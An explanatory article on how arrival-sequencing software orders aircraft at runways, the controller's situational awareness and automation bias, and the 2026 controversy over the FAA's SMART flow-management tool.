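# Automation bias and shared situational awareness in human-AI air traffic sequencing

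## How arriving aircraft are put in order, and by whom

Air traffic sequencing is the part of air traffic control that sets the order in which aircraft reach a runway. A runway normally takes one landing at a time, and at a busy airport flights converge from several directions within minutes of each other, so someone has to decide which lands first and how long to delay the others. Controllers, who are licensed to issue instructions to flights and keep aircraft apart, long did this with paper strips and mental arithmetic. At many large airports, software now proposes the order and revises it as winds, speeds and runway conditions change. The software does not communicate with pilots, so a controller reads the proposed order and acts on it. Safety therefore depends partly on whether the controller's understanding of the traffic matches the plan on the screen, and whether the controller notices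 when the plan is wrong.

### One arrival, from cruise to touchdown

When an airliner is at 37,000 feet, 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from a large airport, an en route controller is responsible for it. This controller works in a control centre that may be far from any runway, and handles one sector, a block of airspace with its own radio frequency. The controller keeps the flight clear of crossing and overtaking traffic and, about 110 miles out, lets it start its descent. If the airport cannot take the flight on time, the en route controller usually absorbs much of the delay, because an aircraft still far from the runway has more room to lose time.

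Another person also shapes the flight's progress but never speaks to its crew. European centres often call this person the sequence manager, and American centres use the title traffic management coordinator. The person in this post watches the whole stream of arrivals, works to the landing rate the airport can sustain, and overrides the software's order when it is unsuitable. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor*, an older overview of an American arrival-planning tool, describes coordinators and en route controllers managing the flow into busy terminal areas together, with help from the tool. A coordinator can change the plan, while a sector controller mostly carries it out, often while handling a dozen other flights.

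An approach controller takes over about forty or fifty miles from the airport. This controller assigns headings, speeds and levels to merge traffic from different directions into one line, and turns each aircraft onto its final approach. A tower controller takes over in the last ten miles or so, checks that the runway is free and gives permission to land. By then the order is nearly fixed, because one aircraft cannot easily overtake another on the same final approach. If the gap between two aircraft is too small, the tower controller's main remedy is to tell the second crew to break off the approach and try again.

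In a handover from one sector to the next, the first controller offers the flight, the second accepts it, and the crew changes frequency. Both controllers need the same understanding of the flight's level, route and any speed restriction, and neighbouring sectors keep standing agreements so that they need not discuss each flight. The US National Research Council's study of automation, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), uses the handover as its example of a decision with easily predicted consequences and fairly low risk. It classes instructions sent directly from a computer to an aircraft as riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them incorrectly. A late change in the landing order makes the handover less simple than this comparison suggests, because the receiving controller may inherit an aircraft whose speed suits the old order.

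### Separation, clearances and holding

Controllers keep aircraft apart by applying a separation minimum, the smallest distance, height difference or time that the rules permit between two aircraft. Where radar coverage is good, typical values are five nautical miles en route and three near an airport, or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one kind of separation is required, so one airliner may pass directly over another if the height difference is maintained. The minimum distance behind a heavy aircraft is larger, often four to six miles, because its wings leave rotating air that can upset a lighter aircraft following it. An aircraft at a typical approach speed of 140 knots covers three miles in about 77 seconds and five miles in a little over two minutes.

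A conflict is a predicted breach of a separation minimum, while a loss of separation is an actual breach. Most losses of separation end without a collision, but the safety margin is already gone, and the outcome depends on how fast the controller or the crews react.

Controllers direct arriving aircraft by issuing clearances, which are authorisations or instructions to a flight, such as a level, heading, speed or holding instruction. The crew repeats the essential parts over the radio so that the controller can catch a misheard number. If the instruction was 24,000 feet and the crew repeats 23,000, the controller corrects it at once. This read-back checks only whether the crew received the message correctly, which is an important limit for sequencing because a crew can accurately repeat a clearance that the controller should not have issued.

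When a delay is too long to absorb by slowing down, the controller sends the flight to a holding pattern, an oval circuit over a fixed point. One circuit takes roughly four minutes at lower levels. Several aircraft can hold over the same point, stacked 1,000 feet apart. Normally the lowest leaves first and the rest step down, so the landing order matches the order of the aircraft in the stack, from bottom to top. If a revised landing order brings forward a flight from higher in the stack, the controller has to get it past the aircraft beneath it while keeping the minimum separation throughout.

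### What a sequencing tool shows

A sequencing tool is software that proposes a sequence, which is the planned order and target times for aircraft to reach a runway or a fix (a named point on the route). A tool for arrivals is usually called an arrival manager, or AMAN. It commonly displays flight call signs in an ordered list or along a vertical timeline marked in minutes. A number beside each call sign shows how much time the flight must lose or gain to meet its target.

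Suppose the airliner in the example is due over its last en route fix at 10:14 and the tool has given it 10:18. The display shows four minutes to lose, and the controller decides how to lose them. If 150 miles remain, slowing from 450 to 400 knots over the ground increases the flying time from 20 minutes to 22 and a half, which absorbs more than half the delay. The controller might absorb the rest by turning the aircraft off its direct track for a while, or might send it once round the hold instead of slowing it. The best choice depends on nearby traffic, because slowing one flight brings the one behind it closer, and a turn may take the aircraft across another stream.

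The display shows a plan for the end of the flight, and the controller decides how each aircraft gets there. Some products also suggest speeds or routes. These suggestions are called advisories, and the controller may accept, alter or reject them. A target time at a fix does not guarantee separation on the way to it. Two flights with well-spaced landing times can still cross at the same level thirty miles earlier.

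The National Research Council sets out a ten-step scale for the automation of decisions, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts alone and ignores the human. A typical arrival manager fits the fourth step, where the computer suggests a single alternative and a person decides what to do with it. The scale describes formal authority, but it doesn't measure how often the person rejects the suggestion or how closely they examine it first. The safety of an advisory tool largely depends on both.

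### The vocabulary of human error with automation

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A controller who has it sees two radar targets, understands that both are heading for the same fix, and expects them to reach it forty seconds apart. A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves and what it will do next. Someone whose mental model of an arrival manager is that it ranks flights only by estimated arrival time will misjudge the tool when other rules also affect the order.

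Shared situational awareness is agreement between team members, human or machine, on the parts of the situation that they all need. They do not need all the same information; a tower controller has little use for the cruising level of a flight 200 miles away. Because software does not perceive in the human sense, awareness shared between a controller and a sequencing tool means that the controller is working to the order and times in the current plan, which an observer can check. The controller and the tool can agree and still be wrong, for example when the controller accepts a plan based on an incorrect wind forecast.

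Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a controller overlooks two converging aircraft that no alert has marked. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output despite evidence against it, as when a controller clears a flight to descend because it is next on the list, although the radar display shows another aircraft directly underneath. Relying on a tool that is usually right is reasonable and does not count as bias. This makes the effect hard to measure, because a fair test needs cases where the tool is wrong and the person could have found out.

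Transparency is how far a system shows the reasons for its output. Conformance is how closely its solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. Researchers have studied both mostly with aids that resolve conflicts, so the findings may not hold for tools that order arrivals.

The National Research Council identified four tasks in which skilled controllers are vulnerable to error: spotting rare and unexpected events, seeing past their own expectations, projecting complicated flight paths forward in space and time, and holding information in working memory. A timeline of arrivals helps with the last two because it does the projection and keeps the result in view. It helps much less with the first two, because a wrong entry in a timeline that is nearly always right is itself a rare and unexpected event, and experienced users expect the timeline to be right.

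### Three kinds of tool in late 2026

Public discussion of AI in air traffic control conflates products that do different work. Arrival managers have been in daily service for decades, and most use rules and optimisation routines written by engineers rather than learned from data. NASA's Ames Research Center developed one, the Traffic Management Advisor, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put into service under a programme called Free Flight Phase 1. Learning-based sequencing assistants are in trials. They use recorded or simulated traffic to learn how to propose an order or target time for aircraft. Flow tools for traffic managers work on a larger scale and further ahead. They forecast where demand will exceed the capacity of an airport or a block of airspace, and recommend other routes or departure times, often before the aircraft has left the gate.

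The most prominent flow tool of 2026 is the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on 22 June that Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, would build it. The $875 million price given in headlines is the value of a 12-year contract that also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a new technical backbone for the FAA's national command centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. SMART's own share must therefore be smaller.

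SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART does not separate aircraft; the fact sheet leaves that responsibility with controllers.

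SMART's connection with sequencing is looser than the name "AI air traffic control" implies. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the FAA also designed SMART to determine the best order of arrivals. The agency's June announcement refers more generally to aligning routes with departure and arrival times. An order that planners set hours ahead would affect which flights reach the edge of the terminal area together. It would not replace the arrival manager's minute-by-minute list, and the controller would still have to handle the aircraft that actually arrive.

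### Who decides, and the dispute over SMART

Limited operations began on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International airports. The FAA then extended the system to control centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November to all 22 of its en route centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling proposals to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities for local management to accept or reject. The Ars Technica account says local controllers make that final decision. At the launch, the FAA itself attributed it to "local leadership", as quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The difference matters because a manager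 weighing a reroute at a planning desk has more time to question it than a controller working live traffic.

According to the FAA, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, a small sample for judging a national system. The figures cover only efficiency, which fits the tool's purpose. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The figures don't show how often specialists rejected a recommendation or accepted a poor one.

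Objections began on the first day. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. He added in a fuller statement, published by Common Dreams as *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, that controllers had no say in the design and no training before the launch. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, neither endorsed nor condemned the tool. It said that it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation and therefore "cannot speak to its effect on the air traffic control workforce", as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports. By contrast, the National Research Council had recommended in 1998 that users be actively involved in developing any new air traffic control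 automation, that it be simulated with people in the loop, and that it be introduced gradually with attention to training.

Dave Riley, a former controller who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, doubts the technology's benefits more than its safety. He expects it to be one more tool for controllers, and points out that it does little about the shortage of thousands of controllers, which forces many to work overtime.

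Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, answered the critics in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He said SMART is a tool for traffic managers, who oversee the airspace as a whole, and has nothing to do with automating air traffic control. He compared it to a chess aid that lets them look four or five moves ahead. "The machine never makes a decision," he said, and he attributed much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with the software.

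His account of who holds authority agrees with the FAA's documents, and it shows that the fear of software directing aircraft by itself is unfounded. It does not rule out automation bias, which by definition affects people who have the authority to decide. A traffic manager who approves nearly every recommendation because the last hundred were sound is still formally the decision-maker. The consequences would differ from those of automation bias at a radar position. If a manager accepts a poor reroute hours ahead, it shows up first as congestion or extra workload, and controllers can still prevent a loss of separation.

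Beyer told Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries. A week later, in October, he helped lead more than two dozen House Democrats in formally requesting a pause by letter. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they had heard that frontline safety workers learned of the rollout only days beforehand or not at all. The following week most Democrats on the House transport committee wrote to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, asking it to examine the FAA's safety work on SMART. They feared that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a fault of generative models, so the word fits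 SMART poorly if Davis's description is right, but a predictive model can still give a wrong forecast with high confidence.

Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again. The FAA had planned 90 days of validation but had expanded nationally on day 50, and the lawmakers wanted to see the performance data that justified this. They also raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Officials told Davis's outlet, NewsNation, that phased testing, employee training and assessments had preceded the expansion.

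MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers Bedford's answers at a House hearing on 1 December. He said that SMART was still being validated with airlines and that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. The expansion, he said, met requests from aviation companies and others who wanted to try the tool on more routes. He described a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather information and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert, and said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around it. Representative Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that if the tool really left controllers' procedures unchanged, the aviation unions ought to be confirming it, but he was hearing the opposite from them. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand,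 Bedford mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project and the separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark.

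## How a sequencing tool calculates an order and why it changes

SMART handles flights hours before they land. An arrival manager starts sequencing them much later, typically 150 to 200 nautical miles from touchdown, and recalculates their order many times as they approach. It uses radar and flight-plan data to predict when each flight would land if there were no other traffic, looks up the gap required between each pair of aircraft, and searches the permitted orders for the one that scores best on a chosen objective. The controller's list shows only that order, without the alternatives or the margin by which they scored worse, which is sometimes a few seconds.

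### Predicting an arrival time

*AMAN Implementation Guidelines* (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010), a handbook for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes the inputs that arrival managers have in common. The flight plan supplies the aircraft type and route, and radar supplies the position. A program called a trajectory predictor combines these with a performance model of the aircraft, a wind forecast and local restrictions, such as a speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. It then estimates when the aircraft would land if there were no other traffic.

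The estimate depends on accurate wind and aircraft performance data. According to Hasevoets and Conroy, some centres load new wind data only at fixed intervals, for example four times a day, and some performance databases cover a few aircraft types and use data from a similar model for the rest. Small errors add up over a long descent. If a flight has 20 minutes to go at 450 knots over the ground and the headwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, it arrives 27 seconds late. An error of less than 2 knots is enough to shift the arrival by five seconds.

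Estimates therefore keep changing. NASA's Traffic Management Advisor, the older American tool, recomputed them with each radar update and recalculated the schedule at least every six seconds. Flights from nearby airports cause larger disruptions because they take off inside the area the tool is planning for. Their actual departure times could differ from the filed ones by up to three hours, so the NASA tool left each flight out of the schedule until a coordinator entered its actual departure time. Once the flight was added, aircraft behind it could be delayed further even though their own progress had not changed.

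### The gap, the rule and the objective

Next the tool needs the minimum gap between each pair of landings. *Algorithms for Scheduling Runway Operations Under Constrained Position Shifting* (Balakrishnan and Chandran, 2010) lists representative American values. A "large" aircraft, the class of most single-aisle airliners, must land at least 157 seconds after a heavy one. A heavy aircraft can land as little as 60 seconds after a large one because it is much less sensitive to the wake ahead of it. The total landing time therefore depends on the order. If two heavy and two large aircraft land alternately, starting with a heavy one, they take 374 seconds from the first landing to the last. If both large aircraft land first, the same four take 225 seconds.

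Once there is an order, a simple rule sets the times. Each aircraft lands at the later of two moments: its own estimate, or the landing time of the aircraft ahead plus the required gap. If aircraft j follows aircraft i, then

t(j) = max( e(j), t(i) + s(i, j) )

where t is a scheduled landing time, e an estimate and s the gap that j needs behind i. The tool works down the list from the first aircraft. Delay passes from each aircraft to the next until a natural break in the traffic absorbs it, and the difference between t(j) and e(j) is the time to lose that appears beside the call sign. For arrivals, the tool only has to check each aircraft against the one directly ahead. As Balakrishnan and Chandran point out, two successive gaps always add up to at least the gap that the first and third aircraft need between them.

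A supervisor can widen the gaps between landings by lowering the landing rate. Thirty landings an hour means an average gap of two minutes, even where the wake rules would allow less. A lower rate, a closed runway or a flight that breaks off its approach can change the landing time of every flight further down the list.

The rule gives times for any order, but the tool needs an objective to choose between orders. Balakrishnan and Chandran examine three: the earliest possible last landing, the smallest average delay, and the smallest maximum delay for any one aircraft. Each objective can produce a different order for the same traffic.

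### How far an aircraft may move

The simplest order is first come, first served, where the tool sorts flights by estimated time. Hasevoets and Conroy describe this as the general principle in European arrival managers, although some tools also spread the delay or group aircraft by wake category. Controllers can predict this order fairly easily, and airlines tend to accept it as fair. However, it wastes runway time whenever heavy and lighter aircraft alternate.

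Allowing any landing order would remove the waste, but 20 aircraft can land in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a controller could not carry out most of them. Researchers therefore limit how many places an aircraft may move from its first-come position. Balakrishnan and Chandran give one to three places as the usual limit. With a limit of one, the third flight in the queue may land second, third or fourth, and 20 aircraft have 10,946 possible orders.

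Their algorithm builds the order place by place, without listing these one at a time. For each partial order, it records the last few aircraft and the earliest time the final one can land. If two partial orders end in the same few aircraft, the same aircraft can follow either, so the algorithm keeps only the faster one. For n aircraft and a limit of k places, the work grows in proportion to n(2k+1)^(2k+2). That is 81 units per aircraft for a limit of one place, 15,625 for two and about 5.8 million for three. The method can also exclude orders in which a flight would land after its latest acceptable time or overtake another on the same route.

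*Integrated Scheduling Model for Arrivals and Departures in Metroplex Terminal Area* (2025) sets the limit at two places, on the grounds that larger changes would give controllers an enormous workload. This limit need not reduce capacity much. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization of Multi-Objective Runway* (2025) cites a 1998 study by Trivizas in which small shifts raised runway capacity by up to 20 percent over first come, first served. He used real traffic data but scheduled take-offs and landings together, so the figure is an upper bound for mixed traffic, not a forecast for an arrivals-only runway.

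A second restriction is the freeze horizon, the time after which the tool no longer reorders an aircraft by itself. NASA's tool had two horizons. For a typical jet, it froze the order about 24 minutes before the flight reached the fix at the edge of the approach area, and the target time about 19 minutes before. Between the two, a flight kept its place in its stream, but its target time could still change. A coordinator could order a full recalculation even after both horizons. The first horizon froze only the order over the fix, so flights from different directions could still change places at the runway.

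Each centre chooses where to put the horizon. Hasevoets and Conroy found that some centres prefer a stable list far from the airport, while others let the tool reorder flights until much later. Freezing the order earlier gives controllers more time to carry out the plan, but bases it on older, less accurate estimates. The handbook quotes Kristian Pjaaten, who led the arrival manager project at the Norwegian provider Avinor, as saying that controllers want the tool to be "stable, correct and strict when traffic builds up" and flexible at other times.

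### Four aircraft and a five-second revision

In a small constructed example, two heavy aircraft, H1 and H2, and two medium ones, M1 and M2, are approaching one runway. SKYbrary's *ICAO Wake Turbulence Category* (2025) lists the weight classes used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. A heavy aircraft has a maximum take-off mass of at least 136,000 kilograms, and a medium one has between 7,000 and 136,000. An FAA comparison of wake rules lists the traditional ICAO minima as five nautical miles for a medium behind a heavy, four for a heavy behind a heavy, and three for a medium behind a medium. A heavy behind a medium has no wake minimum, so according to ICAO's *Introduction to RECAT* the ordinary radar minimum applies, which is three miles in this example. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers three miles in 77 seconds, four in 103 and five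 in 129.

H1 has passed the freeze horizon, but the other three aircraft can still move. Their estimated landing times, measured from H1's landing, are 20 seconds for M1, 40 for H2 and 230 for M2. First come, first served gives the order H1, M1, H2, M2. Each aircraft that is still free may move at most one place from that order, and the objective is to land the last aircraft as early as possible.

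Only three orders are possible. In the best one, M1 follows H1. M1's estimate is 20 seconds, but it needs a gap of 129 seconds behind a heavy aircraft, so it lands at 129. M2 could land 77 seconds later, at 206, but it cannot reach the runway until 230, so it lands then. H2 follows 77 seconds later, at 307. The table gives the last landing time for all three orders, before and after M2's estimate slips by five seconds. The calculation uses unrounded gaps, so some times differ by a second from the sums of the rounded figures.

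| Order | Last landing if M2's estimate is 230 s | Last landing if M2's estimate is 235 s |
|---|---|---|
| H1, M1, H2, M2 (first come, first served) | 334 s | 334 s |
| H1, M1, M2, H2 | 307 s | 312 s |
| H1, H2, M1, M2 | 309 s | 309 s |

When M2's estimate is 230 seconds, the second order is better by less than a second and a half. At 235 seconds, the third order is better, and H2 moves from fourth place to second. The change happens when the estimate passes 231.4 seconds. In the old order, H2 has to wait for M2, so any delay to M2 delays the last landing by the same amount. In the new order, the wake gaps alone set every landing time after H1's, because M2 would have to wait for its turn anyway.

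The new order frees the runway only 3.6 seconds earlier, but it greatly changes how much time the other flights have to lose. H2's time to lose falls from 267 seconds to 63, while M1's rises from 109 to 211 and M2's from 0 to 74. If a controller has already slowed H2 or turned it off its track to absorb four and a half minutes, most of that work was unnecessary, and M1 needs new instructions too.

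The order changed because of a small revision to M2, which moved down one place, but the list alone does not show this. A controller looking for the cause would naturally start with H2, the aircraft that jumped, even though its speed, route and estimate are the same as before. The position limit does not help explain the jump either, because it counts from the first-come order. H2 was third in that order, so a tool that may move an aircraft only one place from it can still make H2 jump two places on the screen.

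When M2's estimate is 230 seconds, each of the three objectives gives a different order for the same traffic. Landing the last aircraft as early as possible gives H1, M1, M2, H2. Minimising average delay gives H1, H2, M1, M2, with a total delay of 353 seconds, against 376 and 379 for the other two orders. Minimising the maximum delay gives first come, first served, in which no aircraft is delayed by more than 166 seconds. A tool set to minimise average delay would have put H2 second from the start and kept it there when M2 slipped. To work out why an order changed, a controller would need to know the objective as well as the traffic.

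The wake rules affect the order just as much. ICAO now offers a scheme of seven wake groups as an alternative to the traditional categories. Under this scheme, an Airbus A320 needs only four miles behind many heavy aircraft, while a small regional jet still needs five. If the medium-behind-heavy gap in the example falls to four miles and everything else stays the same, the first-come order and the H2-first order tie at 283 seconds, both before and after the slip. Balakrishnan and Chandran's algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so there may be no operational reason why one order is displayed instead of the other, and any explanation that gave one would then be false.

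### Penalties for changing the order

A designer can make reordering rarer by adding a penalty to the score of every order except the one already on display. In the example, keeping the old order after the slip gives a last landing at 312.1 seconds, and switching gives 308.6 plus the penalty. The unrounded difference is 3.57 seconds, so any larger penalty prevents the switch. If the tool adds a penalty for each place that an aircraft moves, about 0.9 seconds per place is enough, because H2 moves two places and M1 and M2 move one each.

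Balakrishnan and Chandran suggest scheduling arrivals in steps of about five seconds, because landing times are difficult to control much more precisely than that. M2's revision is one such step, and the new order saves less than one. A penalty of a few seconds would therefore sacrifice little, since controllers and pilots probably could not deliver that saving anyway.

A penalty moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it. With a five-second penalty, H2 moves up to second place only when M2's estimate passes 236.4 seconds, and it drops back only if the estimate falls below 226.4. Between those values the order doesn't change, so small fluctuations in the radar data no longer flip it back and forth. At an estimate of 230 seconds, H2 may be second or fourth, and the reason may simply be that it was already in that position.

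Some designs protect the first-come order instead of the displayed one. In *Behavioral Learning of Aircraft Landing Sequencing Using a Society of Probabilistic Finite State Machines*, Tang and Abbass (2018) simulate a tool that moves aircraft by one place only if the new order shortens the whole landing period by at least 5 percent. They use this threshold to balance runway efficiency against the extra radio instructions that reordering creates. It works like a change penalty, but the tool would still switch between the two reordered lists in the example, because both beat first come, first served by about 8 percent.

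Freezing all four aircraft before the revision would have kept the order without any penalty. M2 and H2 would each have landed five seconds later. But when a revision is large, a frozen order delays every aircraft behind the late one until a person steps in.

When engineers have written the rules and optimisation, a person can trace nearly every change to its cause. Anyone with the inputs and settings can rerun the calculation with M2's old estimate and see H2 return to fourth place. When the order changes, the software could also show that M2's estimate is five seconds later and that the last landing is 3.6 seconds earlier than under the old order. Old manual entries are harder to trace. In NASA's tool, a coordinator could specify that one flight must follow another over the fix at the edge of the approach area, but could not set the runway order this way. If two such instructions conflicted,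 the software suspended the one with lower priority, or the older one if they ranked equally, but did not delete it. Once the conflict had disappeared, the suspended instruction could take effect again and change the order over the fix, long after the person who typed it had turned to other work.

### What learned methods add

Machine learning can replace different parts of this calculation, and the effect on explanations depends on which part it replaces. The smallest change is to use machine learning to predict arrival times. *Gradient-based smart predict-then-optimize framework for aircraft arrival scheduling problem* notes that researchers have successfully used many kinds of machine learning to predict arrival times and the time a flight takes between two points. Thales' *TopSky* product page describes a commercial sequencing tool that uses AI and past traffic data to improve its estimates.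 Thales counts more than 50 deployments of its sequencing products over more than 25 years, though many of these are probably older systems without AI.

If an ordinary scheduling routine still turns the estimates into an order, a controller could still learn that H2 moved because M2's estimate slipped. Whether anyone can say why the estimate slipped depends on the model. A linear regression adds up a handful of weighted factors, so an engineer can read off how many seconds the wind contributed. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees, often hundreds, and has no such simple breakdown. The European ORCI project tried linear regression, random forests and another tree-based method for predicting how aircraft turn on to final approach at Barcelona and Lisbon. It found linear regression the most promising for its balance of accuracy and interpretability, according to CORDIS's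 *Optimised Runway Centreline Interception*, a report on the EU's research portal. ORCI predicts turns and spacing, not the landing order, but its choice suggests that a more opaque model is not always worth using.

The "predict-then-optimize" approach trains the predictor on the quality of the schedules its predictions lead to, whereas ordinary training rewards closeness to the real arrival time. Its estimate for one flight can be a slightly poor forecast and still produce a good schedule overall. Telling a controller that M2 is five seconds late would then be misleading, because the number is partly a forecast and partly an adjustment that tends to give better orders.

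A more ambitious use of learning is to copy the order itself from past decisions. Jung and Lee, in *Prediction Model with a Logistic Regression of Sequencing Two Arrival Flows*, used recorded flight tracks to model which of two aircraft from different entry points controllers had put first, examining factors such as time, speed and traffic density. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the factors into a probability, so the weights show what tended to favour one aircraft over the other, but not why a controller made a particular choice. If a crew had asked for priority because a passenger was ill, and the data didn't include the request, the model could only treat that decision as noise or attribute it to a factor that happened to coincide with it.

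A further step turns the pairwise comparisons into a full list. One method scores each aircraft by adding up its probabilities of going ahead of each of the others. Suppose the model gives flight A a 55 percent chance of going ahead of flight B, so A leads. Then flight C appears, and the model gives A a 60 percent chance of going ahead of C and B a 90 percent chance. A now scores 1.15 (0.55 + 0.60) and B scores 1.35 (0.45 + 0.90), so B leads. C's arrival has reversed the order of A and B, although the direct comparison between them still favours A. An engineer can trace this from the scores, but a controller who knows only that the tool has learned from experienced colleagues would probably look for a reason in A or B.

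Tang and Abbass tested how much of a sequencing method a program can recover from the method's results. They ran 200 randomly generated queues of 20 aircraft through their simulated tool, the one with the 5 percent threshold, and used its orders instead of real controllers' decisions. The learning program received the wake classes in their original order and in the tool's order, but no information about the objective, the required gaps or the threshold. It worked on three aircraft at a time and learned 90 probabilities, each for turning one arrangement of wake classes into another. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, adjusted the probabilities over 1,000 generations to bring the program's orders closer to the tool's.

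On new queues, the best version typically had a different class of aircraft from the simulated tool in six places. Tang and Abbass conclude that the approach can learn the underlying mechanism. That seems generous, since the program matched many of the tool's choices without most of the information that determined them, including arrival times. In the four-aircraft example, M2's slip changes neither the wake classes nor the first-come order, so a program of this kind could not detect the slip and would give the same list before and after it. An engineer can read all 90 probabilities and learn how often the program rearranges a heavy, a small and a large aircraft in a certain way, but they do not show the reason for the rearrangement, which in the original tool was a saving in seconds.

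In reinforcement learning, a program learns to order aircraft without examples of good orders. It chooses which aircraft lands next in a simulation, receives a score such as the delay it caused, and adjusts itself over many thousands of attempts to improve the score. *A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes the choice. The European project TADA is combining a reinforcement-learning agent with controllers' historical data, according to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*.

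The designers of such a system wrote the scoring formula, so they can say what the network learned to optimize in general. But the reason for a single choice is spread over many numerical weights, none of which stands for "M2 is late" or "two heavies together save a gap". Engineers can still test the network by entering M2's old estimate, seeing whether H2 goes back to fourth place, and trying other estimates to find the value at which the order changes. This shows which input mattered in that case but not how the network weighed it.

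They can also apply the scheduling rule to the network's order and to the alternatives, and report that the network's order finishes 3.6 seconds earlier. This would be true, and it might help a controller decide whether to accept the change. But it would be a justification worked out afterwards, and the network might have produced the same order even if it saved no time.

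## How the controller's picture and the tool's order come apart

A sequence change alters the tool's plan at once, but the controller's understanding changes only after they have looked at the list, read it correctly and connected it with the aircraft on the radar display. Any of these steps can fail. Crews keep following their last clearance, so the traffic can look orderly even when the controller's plan differs from the tool's.

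### Awareness of a sequence

In 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley set out a theory that divides situational awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) explain in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* that each level depends on the one before it but does not guarantee the next.

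Suppose an arrival list shows a flight in third place with four minutes to lose. Perception is reading that line. Comprehension is knowing why the flight is third, perhaps because the tool has put two heavy aircraft together ahead of it to save a wake gap. Projection is anticipating what would move it, such as a delay to one of those heavy aircraft. The list supports perception directly and, because its target times are forecasts, part of projection. It usually leaves out the reason for the order, so a controller may know the whole order without knowing how easily it could change.

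The theory is a little too strict here. A controller who has watched a tool bunch heavy aircraft for years may predict the next swap correctly without knowing the rule behind it. But a prediction based on habit is likely to fail when someone changes a setting, such as the tool's objective or the position limit.

Endsley's account of shared situational awareness requires people to agree only where their jobs overlap. For example, an en route controller and an approach controller have to agree on a flight's place in line at the handover.

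Two controllers with the same screen have the same data, but they may not look at it at the same moment or interpret it the same way. One might read a "4" beside a call sign as four minutes the flight must lose, while another, who trained on a different display, might read it as four minutes late. The first would slow the flight and the second might speed it up. If both misread it the same way, the mistake may be harder to catch, because neither says anything that surprises the other.

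In 2006, Neville Stanton and others proposed a rival account in which awareness is spread across people and equipment. In Samardžić and colleagues' summary, a task requires certain pieces of knowledge, along with the links between them, to be active somewhere in the system. On this view, an approach controller might not need to know why a flight is third, as long as the sequence manager knows and says so when the reason no longer applies. This is more realistic for a busy controller, but the manager must know who is about to act on the old reason.

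### Where the pictures diverge

The simplest divergence occurs when the controller misses a change in the tool's order. Flights A and B are approaching the same fix from different directions, and the tool's list has A crossing first. The controller slows B, leaves A at its normal speed and turns to a crew that wants to avoid a storm. Then new wind data arrive and the tool puts B first. The radar display looks normal because both aircraft are flying as instructed. The controller clears A to the lower level, ready for an early handover, and the approach controller receives A before B, although the list now has B first.

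An older FAA study suggests that this is most likely in heavy traffic. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) had 16 controllers handle simulated traffic with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. Each worked as either the radar controller, who handles the traffic directly, or the data controller, who plans ahead and assists. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool, while heavier traffic had the opposite effect. An arrival list tends to change most in heavy traffic, so the data controller, who is best placed to notice a change, might be looking at the radar when it happens. The tool in the study did not order arrivals, however, so the pattern would need to be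 tested with one that does.

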